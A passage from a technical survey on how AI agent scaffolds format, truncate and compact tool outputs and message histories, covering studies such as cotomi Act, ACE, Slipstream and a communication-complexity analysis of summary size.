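| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Labels barely helped the models tell identifiers apart. The archive numbered documents and page scans separately, and the models kept using document numbers as scan numbers. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so a mistaken request returned the wrong scan with no error. Jeffries concludes that software has to check identifiers itself.

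A second model that checks the answers doesn't solve the problem if it receives the same text. For the first three kinds, the checkers accepted false answers all 90 times with the original wording and rejected them all 90 times with the corrected wording.

Jeffries chose cases that were known to cause trouble, so the percentages don't indicate how common the fault is. The models also couldn't make another tool call, and the corrected wording included advice on what to tell the user as well as the missing facts. Jeffries also found the same fault in Hermes, where a search tool cuts lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

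Error messages are formatted text too. If the model sends a malformed pattern to Anthropic's tool search, the result contains "missing ) at position 1", which is enough for the model to correct the call. Jeffries found a less helpful error in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, where a tool reported messages as not found when they were only older than the range it searched.

### Truncated outputs

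Scaffolds also cut outputs that are too long. Suppose the shop's order system returns order 4417 with its full shipping log, and the scaffold keeps only the first 2,000 characters:

```
order: 4417
item: headset, $80.00
delivered: 3 March
carrier log: 212 entries
  ...
-------- the scaffold cuts the output here --------
refund: $80.00 issued 5 March by phone support
```

The last line determines whether a refund is due, because it shows that the customer has already received one. The order the model receives shows no refund, so the model outputs a call to refund $80. The middleware allows the call because it is under the $100 limit, and the shop refunds the customer twice.

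When an output is truncated, a notice saying so gives the model a chance to recover the missing text. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) examined 600 runs of coding agents and found 518 truncated outputs, under 1% of all outputs. When the scaffold added advice to the notice, such as narrowing the search, the agent's next action was a narrower search 76.9% of the time, compared with 44% after a notice without advice. There were only 50 notices without advice, and Kumar did not check whether the agents recovered the missing text. In the refund example, a notice that 200 lines were missing would at least have given the model a reason to ask for the payment section.

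Most outputs in Kumar's sample were short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens depending on the model and scaffold. The sample excluded runs that reached their step limit, and long logs may cause the most trouble in those runs.

Agents use little of the tool output they receive, which is a good reason to shorten it. Park and colleagues counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool outputs. The true figure is probably higher, because an agent can use a line to rule out a possibility without mentioning it. But it is hard to know in advance which lines will matter.

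The model can also write a script that calls the tools and prints only the answer. For example, a script can add up 2,000 expense items and return the names of the two or three people who exceeded a travel budget. Anthropic reports that this approach cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. The model then relies on its own script to select and format what it sees, so if the script adds up the wrong column, the context may contain no sign of the error.

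### cotomi Act

Web pages are especially hard to turn into text because they are long and change after every click. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, describe a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC and measure some of the choices involved. Its scaffold has four main mechanisms:

- **Adaptive observation.** The scaffold converts the page into an accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and text of the kind that screen readers use. By default it sends only the part visible on screen, and the model can request the rest.
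- **Compact history.** The scaffold replaces old copies of the page with short descriptions of what changed, such as "New element: [42] button 'Submit'". The researchers call these verbal diffs.
- **Coarse-grained actions.** The model can scroll straight to a named element, where scrolling by pixels might take dozens of calls.
- **Task decomposition.** If the model's plan contains several independent goals, the scaffold gives each one to a separate agent with its own context.

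The researchers tested the first two in 39 configurations, using Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, on 82 web tasks with three runs each. With the full tree and no information about changes, the agent completed 40.6% of the tasks. Adding verbal diffs to the current page raised this by 12.7 points, to 53.3%, while marking the positions of the changes added only 7.3 points.

Sending only the visible part of the page gave similar accuracy and cut the average time per task from 471 to 184 seconds. Replacing old pages in the history with verbal diffs cut the tokens per step from 23,900 to 6,300. Success rose by a further 1.1 points, less than one task in 82, so it is safest to treat this change as reducing tokens without reducing accuracy. The two uses of diffs overlap, since both show the model what has just changed. Together they gained 13.8 points, less than the 22.1-point sum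 of their separate gains.

The paper's headline result comes from a different test, the 179 WebArena benchmark tasks that people have also attempted. The agent completed 80.4% of them and people completed 78.2%, a difference of about four tasks. Without task decomposition or voting among several candidate actions at each step, the agent completed 76.5%. The paper has no separate figures for decomposition or for coarse-grained actions, so the evidence for those two mechanisms is weaker.

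cotomi Act also provides some of the better evidence on stored memory. It can watch a user's browsing, with consent, and turn it into wiki pages that the model can search. To test this, the researchers wrote pages from successful agent runs on office tasks, as a stand-in for real users. Success rose from about 51% with no pages to as much as 61% with pages for all six kinds of task. On orders from a company catalogue, 48 step-by-step guides raised it from 75% to 99%. Raw transcripts worked best when they covered most kinds of task, but lowered success by 2 points when they covered only one. Real browsing would include mistakes and detours, so these gains may be optimistic.

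### How a false statement persists

Once a false statement is in the context, the scaffold resends it with every later call. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a well-known case, in which an agent played the 1996 game *Pokémon*. A thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink. In the 2004 remake, the drink has to be a special item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the original but spent many hours looking for the TEA, according to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025).

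The mistake probably came from training text about the remake, and the scaffold helped it persist. The model kept a list of goals, which the scaffold included in later contexts. If the TEA was on that list, each new call began with an instruction to find it.

As a safeguard, the scaffold had a second copy of Gemini review the run every 25 turns and try to point out hallucinations, according to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). But the second copy received the same context as the first, so, like Jeffries's checkers, it had no independent source of facts. For a second run, the developers told the model to disregard its prior knowledge, which partly worked. That instruction addresses the source of the error but would not remove a false goal already on the list.

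This case is from 2025, and newer models play much better. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished *Pokémon Crystal*, a later game, including its hidden final opponent, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may have formed fewer false beliefs, recovered from them faster, or planned better, and the race doesn't show which. In October 2026, Breunig still listed this kind of failure, known as context poisoning, among the main ways contexts fail, but illustrated it with the same 2025 Pokémon run. The closest evidence on newer models is Jeffries's experiment, in which three models from 2026 usually repeated a misleading tool output as fact. Each answered only once, so the experiment doesn't show how long such an error would last in a long run.

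## Methods for shortening a long history

The refund conversation takes up a few thousand tokens at most, but a coding agent that works for hours can produce hundreds of thousands. Its scaffold eventually has to shorten the message history before calling the model again. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined the harnesses of five coding agents and found compaction in all of them.

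### Why scaffolds shorten histories

If an agent's history outgrows the context window and the scaffold cannot shorten it, the run ends, even if the agent was about to finish. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents without compaction. On one benchmark, 79% of runs ended this way with a 32,000-token window, compared with 9% with a 128,000-token window.

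Accuracy can fall long before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by Du and colleagues in which longer contexts lowered accuracy by 14% to 85%, even though the models still had all the relevant information. Irrelevant text still lowered accuracy somewhat in a 2026 test. *ACE* (Liao, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The agent answered 47.3% of the questions correctly when every earlier step had to stay in the context, in full or abridged, and 52.7% when the scaffold could also leave steps out.

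Flash-Lite is a small model, and larger models seem to handle compaction better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let contexts grow to different lengths before compacting them. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Earlier compaction keeps contexts shorter but requires more summaries, and these two effects could have cancelled out. Still, the result gives little reason to expect large current models, at these lengths, to show losses as large as those found in 2025.

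Scaffolds vary widely in when they compact the history. Salle and colleagues report that they usually wait until the context window is 90% to 95% full, but according to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads.

Long contexts also cost more on every call, but shortening a history doesn't always save money, because of the prompt cache.

### Why the cache favours leaving old text alone

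Replacing a tool result in the middle of the history invalidates the cache from that point on, just as deleting old reasoning does.

Suppose the scaffold removes E tokens, and S tokens follow them. Let p_r be the price of reading a token from the cache and p_w the price of writing one to it. The change adds a one-off cost of (p_w − p_r)S and saves p_r E on each call from then on, so it pays for itself after

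n = (p_w / p_r − 1) × S / E

calls. At Park and colleagues' prices for Claude Opus 5.5, writing costs more than 20 times as much as reading. With a ratio of 20, removing a 10,000-token result pays off after 38 calls if 20,000 tokens follow it, but after four calls if only 2,000 do. It is therefore cheapest to remove a result soon after it arrives, or to save up several removals and make them together. OpenCode's pruning rule, for example, runs only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

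The server is in a better position than the scaffold to make this trade-off because it tracks what is in the cache. *Contexture* (Ustiugov, 2026) describes a system that removes old text on the server. The system finds tool outputs that later operations have made obsolete, and removes them only when the need for memory justifies losing the cached computation. Such outputs accounted for 64% of the tokens in the final histories studied. Servers using this system handled 20% to 73% more work within their response-time targets than with the best of four alternatives, one of which was ordinary compaction by the scaffold. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points on average and fell by 3.7 points in the worst case.

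Contexture leaves the scaffold's own history unchanged. A developer who reads that history would therefore find text that the model did not receive.

### The main methods

Elision takes the least computation. The scaffold replaces the body of an old tool result with a placeholder and leaves the tool call in place. In their placeholder, Fan and colleagues give the number of lines and characters removed and advise the model to read the file or run the command again. That advice suits a coding agent, whose files are still on disk. In the refund example, repeating `look_up_order` would be harmless, although the new result would show the order's current state rather than its state when the model acted on it. Using the same placeholder for the result of `issue_refund` could lead the model to refund the customer twice.

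To summarise a long history, the scaffold makes a separate call to a model, usually the one doing the task, and replaces the old part of the history with the summary it returns. Fan and colleagues prompt the model to use fixed headings, such as the goal, the files touched, the errors and the next step. Scaffolds differ in what they keep word for word. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the system prompt and the task description. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the new context starts with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so the model sees the user's request only if the summary repeats it.

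Woolford and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Wait...what was I doing?* that a summary is a prediction about what will be needed in the rest of the session. They contrast it with mechanical compaction, in which a fixed rule keeps, shortens or drops messages according to their type and position. Elision is a simple example. Mechanical compaction can't introduce invented details, but it also can't keep an old line on the grounds that it matters more than the rest.

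Storage with recall is meant to shorten the history without losing information. The scaffold saves the full text outside the context and gives the model a tool for fetching it. The model can't see the stored text until it requests it, so the context needs some sign of what is missing.

Some scaffolds keep the history short from the start by delegating work to sub-agents. A sub-agent works on part of the task in its own context and returns a short result, so its searches and failed attempts never enter the main history. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, stores the results of background sub-agents outside the message history, where summarisation cannot alter them, and adds them to the context through a reminder. A sub-agent's report still loses detail, but the sub-agent can choose what to keep based on the question it was given. Salle and colleagues did not test delegation, and the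 cotomi Act experiments did not measure its effect separately.

The model can also manage its own context. The developer-tools company Pydantic offers a tool that lets a model request compaction, for instance when it finishes a phase of work. Another lets the model replace a result it has just received with its own summary. This replacement leaves the cache of earlier text usable, because the replaced text is at the end of the context.

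### A staged algorithm, step by step

Scaffolds often combine these methods. Fan and colleagues' staged strategy uses elision early, because it takes little computation, and summarisation only if elision has not freed enough space. It has a soft threshold at 60% of the usable window and a hard one at 85%. It always keeps the opening instructions and a recent stretch of the history, and the middle region is everything between them. The recent stretch takes up to 30% of the window and includes at least the last two turns.

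After each turn, the scaffold does the following:

1. It adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and the result to the history. If the model asked to recall an old result, it puts that result back.
2. If the history has reached the soft threshold, it saves each bulky tool result in the middle region to a file and leaves a placeholder.
3. If the history is still at or above the hard threshold, it summarises the oldest part of the middle region. Any existing summary goes into the new one.

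In a small example, the usable window is 10,000 tokens, so the thresholds are 6,000 and 8,500. The opening instructions take 1,000 tokens. Each turn adds 200 tokens of reasoning and tool calls and a 1,000-token result. A placeholder takes 50 tokens. The recent stretch can hold 3,000 tokens, enough for two turns.

| After turn | Tokens before | What the scaffold does | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
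| 4 | 5,800 | Nothing | 5,800 |
| 5 | 7,000 | Elides the results of turns 1 to 3 | 4,150 |
| 7 | 6,550 | Elides the results of turns 4 and 5 | 4,650 |
| 22 | 9,350 | Elides the result of turn 20 | 8,400 |
| 23 | 9,600 | Elides the result of turn 21, which leaves 8,650, then summarises turns 1 to 15 in 600 tokens | 5,500 |

From turn 9 on, the history reaches the soft threshold at every turn. Each turn adds 1,200 tokens and elision then frees 950, so the history keeps growing slowly until the scaffold has to summarise it. By then, the agent has done 23 turns of work with one summary.

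A single elision in this phase changes text only two turns from the end, so the server has little to reprocess. The summary changes the text just after the opening instructions, so the server loses almost all of its cached work.

### Five strategies at four window sizes

Fan and colleagues built their own coding harness and changed one part at a time so that they could compare strategies fairly. They tested three of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they tested five strategies at four window sizes, plus one setting without planning and one with fewer tools, for a total of 176 settings.

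The table gives the success rate and the cost per task, averaged over the four models:

| Strategy | 32k window | 64k | 96k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | | | | |
| No compaction | 10.0%, $0.31 | 34.3%, $0.90 | 45.2%, $1.23 | 48.1%, $1.42 |
| Elision | 44.9%, $1.29 | 50.4%, $1.34 | 50.1%, $1.45 | 50.8%, $1.55 |
| Elision with recall | 45.7%, $1.32 | 50.0%, $1.30 | 50.6%, $1.49 | 51.4%, $1.55 |
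| Summarisation | 46.3%, $1.02 | 51.1%, $1.19 | 51.1%, $1.47 | 50.0%, $1.57 |
| Staged | 45.7%, $0.94 | 49.3%, $1.14 | 50.9%, $1.30 | 50.9%, $1.48 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
| No compaction | 18.8%, $0.29 | 23.0%, $0.66 | 24.7%, $1.03 | 26.7%, $1.34 |
| Elision | 29.4%, $1.17 | 30.6%, $1.31 | 29.5%, $1.46 | 28.4%, $1.74 |
| Elision with recall | 25.8%, $1.21 | 28.9%, $1.24 | 28.7%, $1.59 | 30.1%, $1.75 |
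| Summarisation | 29.5%, $0.72 | 32.0%, $1.11 | 30.1%, $1.37 | 28.7%, $1.59 |
| Staged | 28.7%, $0.74 | 30.6%, $1.00 | 30.1%, $1.21 | 30.9%, $1.27 |

Whether an agent used compaction mattered much more than which strategy it used. On SWE-Bench with a 32k window, each of the four strategies raised success by about 35 points, and the differences between them were under two points. With a 128k window, the average benefit was under three points. Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit. At 32k, runs without compaction had a median length of 20 to 30 turns, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. With compaction, the medians were roughly 50 to 180 turns, but the agents otherwise behaved similarly.

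The averages don't show how much the effect differed between models. At 128k, compaction still raised the largest Nemotron model's success rate on SWE-Bench from 59.8% to between 65.2% and 67.4%, while Mistral's rate barely changed from 67.4%.

On SWE-Bench with a 32k window, running without compaction costs about $3.07 per solved task, compared with $2.06 for the staged strategy. Running without compaction looks cheap only because so many runs end early. Of the four compaction strategies, the staged one had the lowest average cost across both benchmarks at every window size. However, Fan and colleagues priced cached input tokens the same as uncached ones. With a caching discount, strategies that frequently edit the history would lose some of their advantage.

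Recall did not improve accuracy overall. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three. In more than half of the settings that offered the recall tool, no model called it. The smallest model made most of the calls. On Terminal-Bench at 32k, it used the tool 4.3 times per task and scored 3.4 points lower than with plain elision. A coding agent can usually reread a file or rerun a test, so it has little need for a stored copy. The result may not apply to agents that can't get old tool results again as easily.

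Elision also did well here partly because of its timing. Ustiugov found that observation masking, a common form of elision, lowered accuracy by 3 to 28 points. But Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which masking solved as many SWE-bench tasks as summarisation, at a lower cost. In that experiment, masking replaced every tool output older than a fixed number of turns, even when the window had plenty of room left. Fan and colleagues' plain elision starts only when the window is 85% full, so it may remove fewer results that the agent still needs.

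### Planning and tools in the same harness

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model can keep a list of tasks and update it with a tool. The scaffold stores this plan outside the message history and adds the latest version to every call, so compaction cannot remove it. The researchers tested the harness without the plan and, separately, without the file and search tools, which left the model to work through `bash`, the command line. Both tests used the staged strategy and a 128k window.

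| Setting | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | | | | |
| Plan and all tools | 25.2%, $0.09 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 68.6%, $3.14 |
| No plan | 13.6%, $0.02 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.0%, $4.65 |
| Command line only | 10.2%, $0.03 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
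| Plan and all tools | 13.5%, $0.14 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 37.1%, $2.22 |
| No plan | 9.0%, $0.08 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 39.3%, $3.71 |
| Command line only | 3.4%, $0.02 | 23.6%, $0.41 | 50.6%, $1.70 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

Without a plan, 69% of the smallest model's SWE-Bench runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 28% with a plan. The two strongest models solved slightly more tasks without a plan, but at a higher cost. On SWE-Bench, planning cut the 550B model's median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model spent less time checking a fix it had already made.

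The effect of the tools depended on the model and the task. The smallest model kept calling file tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its command-line runs on Terminal-Bench. The 550B model did better with the command line alone and cost about half as much on SWE-Bench, because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-Bench but gained nearly seven on Terminal-Bench.

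Each setting ran once per task, and one Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so small differences on that benchmark mean little. The large effects for the smallest model are convincing. For the stronger models, the safest reading is that a plan reduces cost without noticeably changing the success rate.

### Compaction in long runs by larger models

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on longer tasks. They used OpenCode throughout and changed only the compaction. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

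- **PaperBench** asks an agent to reproduce a machine-learning paper. They used three of its papers.
- **ProgramBench** asks it to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. They used two programs.
- **PostTrainBench** asks it to train a small language model. They used two models with three target tests.

The main results cover three of the four models tested: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, with 400,000. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged at most one compaction per run, so its results provide almost no evidence about compaction.

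The researchers first varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, all three models averaged two compactions or fewer. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little across these settings. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores were roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to show an effect for any model.

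The number of compactions does not fully explain this difference. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Newer models may write better summaries, or their training may include more work that continues from a summary, but Salle and colleagues cannot tell which.

They then compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. On PaperBench, the results were:

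| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, with old tool results elided | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Same, with the full history saved to disk | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Same, with older reasoning dropped first | No fall | 0.43 | No fall |
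| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

None of the alternatives reliably beat the default on this benchmark or the other two. Saving the full history to a file did not help, although the summary included the file's location. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' result on recall, with much stronger models and a different scaffold.

GPT-5.4's fall from 0.59 to 0.43 suggests that old reasoning can hold information found nowhere else in the history, such as why the agent rejected an approach. Oddly, the other two models lost nothing, and each score comes from only six runs, two for each of three papers. The result is a good reason to test a compaction method on the model that will use it, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 generally needs its old reasoning.

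Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and most of the agent's progress is in files it can reread. As a contrast, they cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which an agent that used GPT-5 and compaction scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. Task scores can miss other losses, such as rules that disappear from the summary.

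### Restoring what a summary left out

Most scaffolds carry the last shortened history forward, so a detail one summary drops is missing from all later ones. ACE, by Liao and colleagues, instead goes back to the full record before every call.

ACE stores each step both as raw messages and as a short abstract written by a second model. Before each call, another model receives the task and all the abstracts and decides whether each step should appear in full, as an abstract or not at all. The task description and the latest step always appear in full. A step that the scaffold leaves out of one call can therefore return in the next.

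On GAIA, this worked better than simpler methods that kept only the last five steps in full:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 38.8% | 46.1% |
| Drop older steps | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| Summarise older steps | 40.0% | 38.8% |
| ACE | 42.4% | 52.7% |

All three forms were useful. Without the option of showing old steps in full, accuracy fell to 27.3% with GPT-4.1 and 37.6% with Flash-Lite. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 22.8% to 20.8%.

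ACE also needs extra model calls at every step, and changing how an early step appears invalidates the cache from that point on. A model makes these choices from the abstracts alone, so it has no direct sign of any detail that an abstract omits. ACE seems best suited to research tasks where early evidence may matter much later and accuracy is worth the expense.

Chen and colleagues' Slipstream uses ordinary summaries but checks each one before using it. When the history reaches the threshold, one model call writes a summary while the agent carries on with the full history. A second model call, the judge, then compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime, checking that it contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If either check fails, the scaffold repairs the summary.

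In one of their examples, a coding agent had to remove calls to a function from `a.py` but leave those in `b.py`. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. An agent working from the full history would have left `b.py` alone, and the judge could have detected the conflict. About 90% of the failures Chen and colleagues found were omissions rather than distortions like this one.

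Slipstream raised accuracy in all 12 configurations tested, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Running the summariser in parallel without the judge brought almost no gain in accuracy, so the judge's check seems to be responsible. Running it in parallel also cut total time by 11% to 40%, since ordinary compaction had taken up 26% to 44% of each run.

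The judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries, which seems low for gains of this size. But the SWE-bench thresholds were only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so each run compacted several times, and any of those summaries could have been faulty. The models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, were also small. Stronger models that compact once or twice in a run would probably gain less. The method can't catch an omission that only matters later. On SWE-bench, 12% of errors first appeared more than three steps after compaction, outside the period the check usually covers. No check can make an arbitrarily short summary sufficient, because there are formal lower bounds on how much information it has to keep.

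### What the agent knows about its own compaction

A scaffold can give the model notes on what was removed, how far to trust what remains and where to find the rest. Woolford and Suzuki tested whether such notes help an agent stick to a plan, using a case they found in an automatically generated coding session in which Claude Sonnet played the user. The simulated user asked why text copied from a terminal contained unwanted line breaks. The agent realized it could intercept the program's own copy function, but its history was first compacted before it had written any code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better approach was impossible.

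Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction, changing only the method. The model was Qwen3.8-27B. Their own method keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, and adds guidance and a recovery tool. They compared it with an ordinary summary and with pi-vcc, a popular extension that leaves a shorter digest. Blind scorers then checked whether the agent had built what it had originally planned.

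| Method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Their method | 24 of 35 |
| Their method without the guidance | 20 of 35 |
| Their method without recovery of old reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Ordinary summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

The guidance made no statistically significant difference, though the experiment could have detected only a large one. It is sensible to include, but there is no good evidence yet that it works. The agent's own words seem to matter more, because the method still beat the two alternatives when the agent could not recover its old reasoning. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the method without access to old reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while an ordinary summary kept it in none of 20. All 20 summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function.

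These results all come from one session, which the researchers chose because compaction under pi-vcc had lost the plan. That choice could make the alternatives look worse than they usually are. The comparison within this session is credible because the tests were registered in advance and the scoring was blind.

Some researchers are giving the agent more control over compaction. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to write its own checkpoints. The scaffold still controls the timing. It prompts for a checkpoint only after the agent has verified its work, which avoids interrupting a half-finished change. If an attempt fails, the scaffold waits three steps before trying again.

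*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes a harness called ext that goes further by having the agent write the compaction policy. eBPF is a Linux feature that loads small programs into the core of the operating system after a verifier has checked them. Similarly, ext loads an agent's policy only after a verifier has proved that the policy satisfies specified rules.

In Wang and Akella's demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 builds a social media server within a context budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude Code ends a session if the context fills up again right after compaction three times in a row, and Wang and Akella conclude that the timing of compaction decides whether the build finishes. They ran each setup only once, so the outcome could be luck. The verifier also can't guarantee a good summary, since a policy can satisfy every rule and still discard a detail that the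 agent needs later.

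## The least information a summary must keep

A scaffold has to shorten the history before anyone knows the next question, so it may drop a detail that the answer depends on, such as the delivery date of order 4417. Tirmazi and colleagues study how long a summary must be to avoid such failures, regardless of how capable the model writing it is.

In principle, the scaffold could wait for each question and write a new summary from the full record. For a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that each 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to generate with Claude Fable 5. Caching could reduce the $8 spent on input, but not the rest. Most agents carry the last summary forward instead because of this expense.

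### Selection and generation

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game against an opponent who represents the agent's future needs. The opponent picks a history made up of separate items, such as error messages, design decisions or instructions. The compaction algorithm must then reduce the history to at most B bits before a question arrives. A score between 0 and 1 measures the answer's quality, and the error is one minus the score.

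In the selection game, the algorithm keeps some items and drops the rest. Each item has a size, and the total size of the kept items must not exceed B.

In the generation game, the algorithm can write any message of at most B bits. A strategy consists of a condenser, which turns the history into the message, and an interpreter, which turns the message and the question into an answer. In an agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that uses it. Codex and Gemini CLI compact by generation alone, while Claude Code and OpenCode also use selection on tool results.

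The game has two versions. In the first, the history and the question come from a known probability distribution, and the error is an average. In the second, the opponent chooses the worst possible history and question without seeing what the algorithm kept. The second version needs at least as large a budget as the first, because a strategy with a low average error may still fail badly on a rare case.

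### Summarising as one-way communication

The mathematics comes from communication complexity, a field that studies how much information people or machines must exchange to solve a problem together. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes its simplest setting, in which Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends one message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from that message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the smallest number of bits that is enough in every case.

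Some problems need only a very short summary. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a string of 0s and 1s, and Bob has to work out whether the total number of 1s in both strings is even. Alice only needs to send Bob one bit to tell him whether her own count is even.

For other problems, a summary must keep all the information. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a set of packages drawn from n possible ones, and Bob must decide whether the two sets overlap. Alice can send her whole set in n bits, one for each possible package, and Roughgarden proves that no shorter message always works. Alice could have any of 2ⁿ sets, but there are only 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages of n − 1 bits, so at least two different sets must share a message. Those two sets differ in at least one package. If Bob's set contains only that package, the correct answer is yes for one of Alice's sets and no for the other, but Bob sees the same message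 in both cases and has to give the same answer. Even if Bob only has to be right two-thirds of the time, the message must grow in proportion to n.

Tirmazi and colleagues' first theorem connects this to compaction. For any set of possible questions, the smallest budget at which some generation strategy keeps the error at or below ε is

B_min(ε) = R(ε),

where R(ε) is the one-way communication complexity of the matching problem at the same error. In the matching problem, Alice has the history and Bob has the question.

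The proof treats the condenser as Alice and the interpreter as Bob. Any generation strategy is a way for Alice and Bob to communicate with the same message length and the same error on every input, and vice versa. If a strategy makes random choices, this equivalence holds for each outcome of those choices, so it holds on average.

The proof is short because the two problems are the same. Roughgarden calls a similar link, between communication and algorithms that process a stream of data, "genius and near-trivial at the same time", which seems right here too. The theorem is useful because researchers have worked out the communication complexity of many kinds of question, and those results apply to compaction. A lower bound obtained this way holds for every model, since no model can recover information that the summary doesn't contain.

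### When selection needs ten times the budget

The paper also proves that generation sometimes needs a smaller budget than selection. Suppose the shop sells 1,024 products and gives each a 10-bit code, just long enough to tell them all apart. A conversation may mention any number of them. The only later question is which ones it mentioned, and the answer must be exactly right.

A generation strategy can write one bit per product, in catalogue order, with a 1 for each product mentioned. This always takes 1,024 bits.

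A selection strategy has to keep codes, at 10 bits each, and in the worst case it needs 10,240 bits, even if it can drop some codes and have the interpreter infer them. The conversation could mention any of 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of products, and each must lead to a different set of kept codes, or the interpreter would give the same answer for two of them. There are also exactly 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of codes to keep, so the strategy has to use every one, including the set of all 1,024 codes. It can keep all the codes only if the conversation mentioned all the products, so in that case it can't drop any.

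This is a worst case. If a conversation mentions 20 products, their codes take only 200 bits. The one-bit-per-product message works only if the interpreter has the catalogue in the same order, and the theorem's budget excludes the catalogue. The theorem proves that a free-form message can be shorter than a selection, but not that a language model's summaries usually are.

### Bloom filters

Many later questions are about membership, such as whether a codebase uses a certain outdated function. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, a Bloom filter can hold enough information in very little space to answer them.

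The filter starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If they are all 1, the item is probably in the set, but the result could be a false positive because other items may have set those bits by chance.

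For N items and a false positive rate of ε, a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 N log₂(1/ε) bits. With 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is

1.44 × 15,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 143,500 bits,

or about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. For an arbitrary set, any method that never misses a member needs at least N log₂(1/ε) bits, here about 99,700, so the Bloom filter is fairly close to the best possible.

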